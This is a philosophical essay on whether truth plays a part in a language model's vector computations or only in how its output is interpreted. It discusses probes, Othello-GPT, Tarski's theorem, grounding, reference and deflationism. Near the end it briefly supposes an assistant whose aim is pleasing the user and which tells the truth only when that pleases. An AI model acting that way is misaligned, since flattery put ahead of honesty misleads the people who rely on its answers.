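The evidence for several partly independent signals is moderately good. In Tran's dialogues, stated confidence and the probe moved in opposite directions, which two measures of the same quantity would not do. A misplaced cut-off on a single signal can make a probe and an answer disagree, as in Qwen3-0.6B, but it can't cause opposite movements. The averaging result on SciQ also suggests that a model's answers and its probes contain different information. Tran cites two other studies from 2026 that support separate signals. Miao and Ungar found that the direction for accuracy was nearly at right angles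 to the one for stated confidence, and Kumaran changed how often Gemma models abstained by steering along a direction specific to stated confidence. The signals may not all concern truth, since stated confidence in Qwen2.5-7B fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy rose. Steering along Tran's frozen direction would show whether that signal affects behaviour. If it does, lowering it should make the model give up its persistent errors more readily.

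## Whether truth belongs only to a level above the vectors

Probes can read a truth signal from a model's activations, and changing the activations can change the model's answers. One can still hold that truth, properly speaking, exists only above the vectors, in a dialogue, a tool or a reader. The main argument for this view has three premises:

1. Every step from the text to the probabilities is arithmetic on vectors.
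2. Truth appears neither in the definition of any step nor in the target of training.
3. Whatever the definition of the operations leaves out plays no part in them.

If all three are right, truth plays no part in the computation and enters only when someone interprets the output. Shanahan argued on similar grounds in 2022 that a model's mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth.

Nobody disputes that the steps are arithmetic. The premise about training holds for next-token prediction, but not for later training that rewards correct answers. The premise about definitions matters more, because without it the argument fails even for a model that has only learned to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a similar argument the redescription fallacy. That argument infers from the training target that a model only predicts tokens. Herrmann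 and Levinstein reject this step from goal to means.

### What a calculator's circuits leave out

A pocket calculator adds, but an engineer can describe its circuits completely without mentioning addition. One of the simplest circuits has two input wires and two gates. One gate outputs a high voltage when both inputs are high, and the other outputs a high voltage when exactly one is.

| Inputs | "Both" gate | "Exactly one" gate | With high as 1 and low as 0 |
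|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 0 + 0 = 00 |
| low, high | low | high | 0 + 1 = 01 |
| high, low | low | high | 1 + 0 = 01 |
| high, high | high | low | 1 + 1 = 10 (binary for two) |

Chains of similar circuits add longer numbers. The description of the gates doesn't mention addition, so if whatever it leaves out played no part in their operation, no calculator could add. The premise about definitions is therefore false as it stands. Sensitivity to truth could be a pattern in what a model's layers do together, just as addition is a pattern in what the gates do together.

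A defender of the argument can answer that addition, too, exists only in how we read the circuit. If we read high as 0 and low as 1, the same two gates always produce one more than the sum, and nothing in the wires determines which reading is right. But the reader supplies only the code. Someone who has worked it out from a few known sums can get all the others from the machine without being able to add. Truth probes are similar. Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements about numbers to find a direction, which then sorted statements about Spanish words, none of them used to find it, into true and false.

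Engineers design calculators to add, whereas nobody designs the layers of a language model to track anything in particular. A network can still learn to track something during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe one that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. It represented the numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees, and their sum of 420 degrees is the same position as 60 degrees, which is 2. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. It learned the general method only after about 10,000 passes through the data. However, it was trained to produce correct sums, so the example does not show whether a network can learn to track something that is not part of its training target.

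Othello-GPT is a better test of that. This small transformer learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists such as "F5 D6 C3", and neither its operations nor its training target included a board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, probes could still read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed the activations for a square, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board. Millière and Buckner add that later work found many local, sometimes conflicting rules inside the model rather than one consistent procedure.

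The moves in an Othello game determine the state of the board, but the words "Paris is in France" do not determine where Paris is. A model can be right about Paris only because its training text depended on the facts. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes on Llama-2 models recovered the locations of places from the activations for their names, and that the plotted results closely matched real geography. This is some evidence that facts can leave a trace in a model through its training text. It does not prove that a model uses the locations, let alone that it tracks truth in general, but it makes it hard to maintain that a system of arithmetic could not track truth.

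The premise about definitions would also apply to people. No description of how a neuron fires mentions truth, so a reader's brain would need its own interpreter for truth to play any part in it. Goldstein and Levinstein object to arguments from training on related grounds. Human cognition also involves a great deal of statistical learning, they argue, and nobody concludes that humans understand nothing.

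### Whose truth a probe reads

Perhaps truth comes from the probe rather than the model. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his opinions. Similarly, a probe's readings can depend on the model's vectors without being the model's opinions.

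That is one reason to require that the model use what a probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann also adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's condition that an internal pattern represents a property only if it can misrepresent it.

The condition about misrepresentation concerns what an internal state is for more than it concerns probes. Millière and Buckner discuss the example of a nerve cell in a frog that responds to flies and occasionally to bees. Its response to a bee is an error if the cell represents flies, but not if it represents flies or bees. To choose between these descriptions, many philosophers ask what the cell's responses did for the frog's ancestors. For a network, training can take the place of this history. Millière and Buckner say that next-token prediction does not seem suited to giving internal states the function of representing the world. They cite an argument by Dimitri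 Coelho Mollo and Millière that later training on human preferences can do this, because it selects internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers. Goldstein and Levinstein require less, since on their view training on prediction already selects for tracking the world if doing so helps a model predict the next word.

Millière and Buckner also describe how to test for misrepresentation, using grammar as their example. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, it probably misrepresented the subject if a probe classifies the subject as plural and shifting the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb. A similar test for truth would start with a false statement that the model accepts. If a probe classifies the statement as true, and shifting the activation towards "false" makes the model reject it, the mistake was in the model's computation, not in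 how someone interpreted the output. The test would need controls, because pushing the model towards answering "No" could have the same effect.

### Tarski's theorem and limited truth

A theorem of Tarski's, published in 1933, can seem to place truth above any system whatever. It concerns the language of first-order arithmetic, which can express addition, multiplication and phrases such as "for every number". Kurt Gödel had found a way to give each sentence of this language a code number, so that a formula about numbers can indirectly be about sentences. If ⌜A⌝ is the code number of the sentence A, and "true" means true of the natural numbers, the undefinability theorem is:

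> The language of arithmetic has no formula T(x) such that, for every sentence A of that language, T(⌜A⌝) is true if and only if A is true.

The proof assumes that there is such a formula and derives a contradiction. If T(x) is a formula of the language, so is "not T(x)". For any formula F(x), Gödel's method makes it possible to construct a sentence that is true if and only if F holds of the sentence's own code number. Applied to "not T(x)", the method produces a sentence L for which

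> L is true if and only if T(⌜L⌝) is not true.

By the assumption about T, however,

> T(⌜L⌝) is true if and only if L is true.

Together, these lines imply that L is true if and only if it is not true, so the formula T(x) cannot exist. L is a version of the liar sentence, with a code number in place of the words "this sentence".

The theorem depends on the words "for every sentence". For a finite list of sentences, a formula can simply list the code numbers of the true ones. Truth is also easy to define for some infinite sets. A simple program can check any equation like 7 × 8 = 56 by working out both sides. The theorem also allows a richer language to define truth for the sentences of arithmetic, though not for all of its own. A probe that sorts statements about cities has a far narrower task than the one the theorem rules out, since none of the statements is about its own truth.

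No classifier can correctly label the liar-like sentence "This classifier labels this sentence false." If the classifier labels it false, the sentence is true, and if it labels it true, the sentence is false. But this doesn't prevent a classifier from correctly labeling ordinary sentences, such as those about Paris.

The theorem also gives no reason to place truth at a level above the model if that level is more software. Arithmetic can define anything that a computer program computes, so no program can correctly label every sentence of arithmetic as true or false. A model combined with a calculator or a second model is still a program, so the same limit applies.

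### Words about words

"Paris is in France" can be true only if "Paris" refers to a city, and a model trained on text has encountered that city only through other words. Millière and Buckner illustrate this problem, which goes back to Stevan Harnad, with someone who tries to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone and finds each word defined only by more words. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concluded that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because its training does not connect language to the world. Shanahan likewise held that only the people who ask the questions connect a model's words with the facts.

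Bender and Koller illustrated their view with an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a highly intelligent octopus listens in on the cable. It has never seen a tree, but it learns the patterns of their conversation well enough to imitate either of them. Then one person invents a catapult and talks about it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus cannot understand what the catapult is or work out how it behaves.

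Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus. It can predict what people will say about the catapult, so it carries information about the catapult, but the story does not specify whether anything inside the octopus mirrors the catapult's structure. They point out that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They also cite an experiment in which transformers learned to predict sequences generated by a hidden process. The transformers' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, in the geometric arrangement that theory predicted. The experiment supports the idea that a model can learn about hidden causes from sequences, but because the process was artificial, it does not show how much of the world a model can learn from ordinary text.

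A different reply is that words refer through their history of use. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the theory that a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to the occasion when somebody first gave the person that name. A speaker can therefore refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this idea to language models, whose training text consists of words that already have such histories. One difficulty is that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Some philosophers reply that a model's design can replace this intention, because it ensures that the model continues existing usage. Others think that mechanical repetition is enough. Both replies have trouble explaining how names that a model invents can refer, such as names for parts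 of a picture it has drawn with keyboard characters.

If the historical theory applies to models, the word "Paris" in their sentences refers to the city, and what they say about it can be true or false. This would also hold for a model that got every fact about Paris wrong. The theory therefore explains what a sentence is about but doesn't show whether the model's computation depends on the sentence being true.

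That requires the reply that tracking truth helps prediction. Levinstein and Herrmann defend this reply but don't claim that tracking truth must always help. In some theoretical models of evolution, true beliefs bring little advantage, and in others an organism does better by not learning from its environment at all. So whether an accurate record of the world helps a model predict text is mostly an empirical question.

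*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes five positions, from the view that models have only syntax to the view that only chatbots can refer, because they learn from human feedback. Søgaard thinks that both chatbots and other language models refer, partly through their internal structure and partly through their history. As evidence, he notes that researchers have matched word vectors from different languages without a dictionary, which he argues would be impossible if the vectors recorded only syntax and the inferences that connect sentences.

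The matching is impressive, but it connects one set of vectors with another, and the two sets could have similar shapes because people use both languages to describe the same world. Søgaard partly allows for this. He distinguishes weak reference, which is to another representation of the world, from strong reference, which is to the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak kind.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model so good that training on feedback leaves all its numbers unchanged. On that view, the model with this training would refer to things while an identical copy without it would not, which he considers absurd. But such a difference may be possible. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a photograph of one identical twin represents that twin and not the other, although it resembles both perfectly. If words work like the photograph,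 two identical sets of vectors could differ in what they are about. Part of what makes a model's sentences true would then lie outside the vectors, in the past rather than in a level that interprets the output now.

### A space of propositions

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* gives a more formal version of the view that truth enters with interpretation. It uses category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a person's question to a set of propositions:

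> Human route: question → texts → propositions
>
> Model route: question → prompt → model → output → propositions

A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it holds. A proposition P is true exactly when the actual world, w*, belongs to P. On the route through the model, only the last step leads to something with a truth value.

The framework also defines when an answer is sound. For a person in the situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that an idealized person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) the set that the reader draws from the model's output. The answer is sound if

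> P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Suppose someone asks what photosynthesis needs, and the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water as answers. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. An answer that added soil would be a hallucination. A refusal to answer is always sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

Soundness differs from truth, because a sound answer can be false if the texts are wrong. The model route can also fail by this standard when its answer happens to be true, since an answer that the texts do not support still counts as a hallucination.

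The framework treats the trained model as a single object and deliberately leaves out what happens inside it. It can therefore show where a string acquires a truth value, but not whether the activations differ between true and false statements. The human side of the framework has an extra arrow for experience, which leads directly from the person's situation to the world. The paper argues that models lack this arrow and get around the problem by using text that people have already connected with the world. It also calls hallucinations intrinsic to the architecture, but the definition alone does not establish this, because it allows a model to be sound in every situation.

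### Indifference to truth

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that models are indifferent to the truth of what they produce. They drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who have to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. On this account, even a model's correct answers come from a process designed only to produce plausible text.

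Indifference to truth can mean having no preference for it, or it can mean that truth makes no difference to what one does. A thermometer has no preference about the temperature but still responds to it. The experiments on activations count against indifference in the second sense. In Llama-3-8B, for instance, false statements in the prompt made the model less confident in correct answers. Søgaard, who mentions Hicks and his colleagues among those who argue from the prediction task, gives another reason to doubt that models are indifferent in this sense. He argues that a model has too little memory to store most of its training text, so it has to predict the missing words in a physics textbook, and predicting them well requires some grasp of the book's content. Training would then lead a model to register facts without making it prefer truth.

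There is a better case for indifference in the sense of a lack of preference. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an argument that current training methods produce shallow habits, which vary with the prompt and are no substitute for reasoning about norms. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as Millière and Buckner describe their position, argue for the other side. They start from the ordinary observation that chatbots answer questions. Answering a question, they argue, makes sense only as the act of someone with beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts the observation should also accept that chatbots have both. But a chatbot could answer a question with the intention of sounding convincing, so the argument would show that it has some aims without showing that truth is one of them.

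If Hicks and his colleagues are right, their argument applies to the chatbot as well as to the underlying network. The human reader would have to judge what is true, and the argument gives no reason to think that a dialogue system adds a concern for truth that is missing from the vectors.

### If "is true" adds nothing

The argument from vector arithmetic assumes that truth would be a further ingredient in the computation, but deflationists deny that there is any such ingredient. Frank Ramsey observed that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than "Caesar was murdered". On this view, people need the word "true" mainly for generalizing. "Everything Mary says is true" replaces an endless list: if Mary says that lemons are yellow, then lemons are yellow; if she says that grass is green, then grass is green; and so on.

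According to deflationism, then, a model that understands the word "true" should have two skills. It should accept "It is true that lemons are yellow" whenever it accepts "Lemons are yellow". It should also be able to infer that lemons are yellow from "Everything Mary says is true" and "Mary says that lemons are yellow". Comparing next-token probabilities would be a poor test of the first skill, since writers often follow an "It is true that" clause with "but". Comparing the model's answers to questions would be better. A model that calls bananas yellow but denies that "Bananas are yellow" is true would be missing part of the use of "true".

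A deflationist would not expect the activations for all true statements to have something in common. "Paris is in France" is true because of where Paris is, and "7 × 8 = 56" is true because of arithmetic. A model could handle both correctly without a general truth direction, so probes that fail to transfer between subjects would not show that the model lacked anything. Finding a general direction would not refute deflationism either, because the direction might mark statements that the model would use in later predictions, which would be useful for generalizing even if truth is not a substantial property.

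Deflationism leaves the problem of reference unsolved, however. Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith objected in 1994 that the sentence "Grass is green" is true only if both grass is green and the sentence means that grass is green. A deflationist can avoid the objection by applying "true" to propositions instead of sentences, but then needs a separate account of how a string of tokens expresses a proposition.

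Michael Dummett raised a different difficulty, which is that people are also supposed to aim at truth when they assert something. Deflationists reply with another list: one should assert that grass is green only if grass is green, that lemons are yellow only if lemons are yellow, and so on. A model's assertions would then have to depend on the facts about each subject. The model would not need a separate goal called truth, but it would need to be the kind of system that makes assertions.

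### What stands above the vectors

The network in a deployed chatbot plays the role of an assistant, often has access to search and other tools, and produces text for human readers. Of these features, the assistant role most resembles a speaker. According to Millière and Buckner, developers create it by training a base model, which only continues text, on examples of good responses, and then adjusting it with human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. A base model may respond to a question with three more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems, and that response contains no false statement. The assistant role contributes to truth by turning the output into answers that someone can hold to a standard.

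However, developers produce the role by changing the numbers in the matrices and by adding instructions to the text, and these instructions pass through the same layers as everything else. An assistant is in this sense a pattern in the computation, as addition is in a calculator, and not a separate mechanism on top of it. The pattern is rather unstable. Goldstein and Levinstein note that small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably, and that most of an agent's goals come from its user. They consider whether a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation. An assistant with that aim would tell the truth only when doing so pleased the user.

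Search can give a model text about events after its training, such as a news report that names a baseball player's new team when the model would otherwise name the old one. Other tools can reveal a model's errors more directly. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that write a program, run tests on it and revise their plans when something fails. The probability the model assigned to its code does not determine whether the program passes. Cameras can also connect a model to the world, since some models represent pictures and words in the same vector space.

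Tools can make up for missing or outdated information, but they cannot fully replace a truth signal inside the model. Their results come back as tokens or vectors, which the model can process incorrectly or fail to use. A search can also return a page with false information. A sound internal evaluation of statements would matter more in these cases, because the output depends on which of two conflicting sources the model follows.

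Human readers determine what a question and its answer are about. "What is the capital of Georgia?" may come from someone interested in the American state or in the country. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, a safe response to an ambiguous prompt contains only propositions that would be sound for everyone who might have written it. Neither "Atlanta" nor "Tbilisi" meets this condition, so the model would have to ask which Georgia is meant or decline to answer. Once the reader clarifies this, one of the two answers is safe. The paper also lists readers' misinterpretations among the ways an answer can go wrong.

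Readers can also check an answer by consulting a map, repeating a measurement or going to see for themselves, and a network without tools can do none of these things. This is the strongest reason for associating truth with readers, but the answer was already true or false before they checked it.
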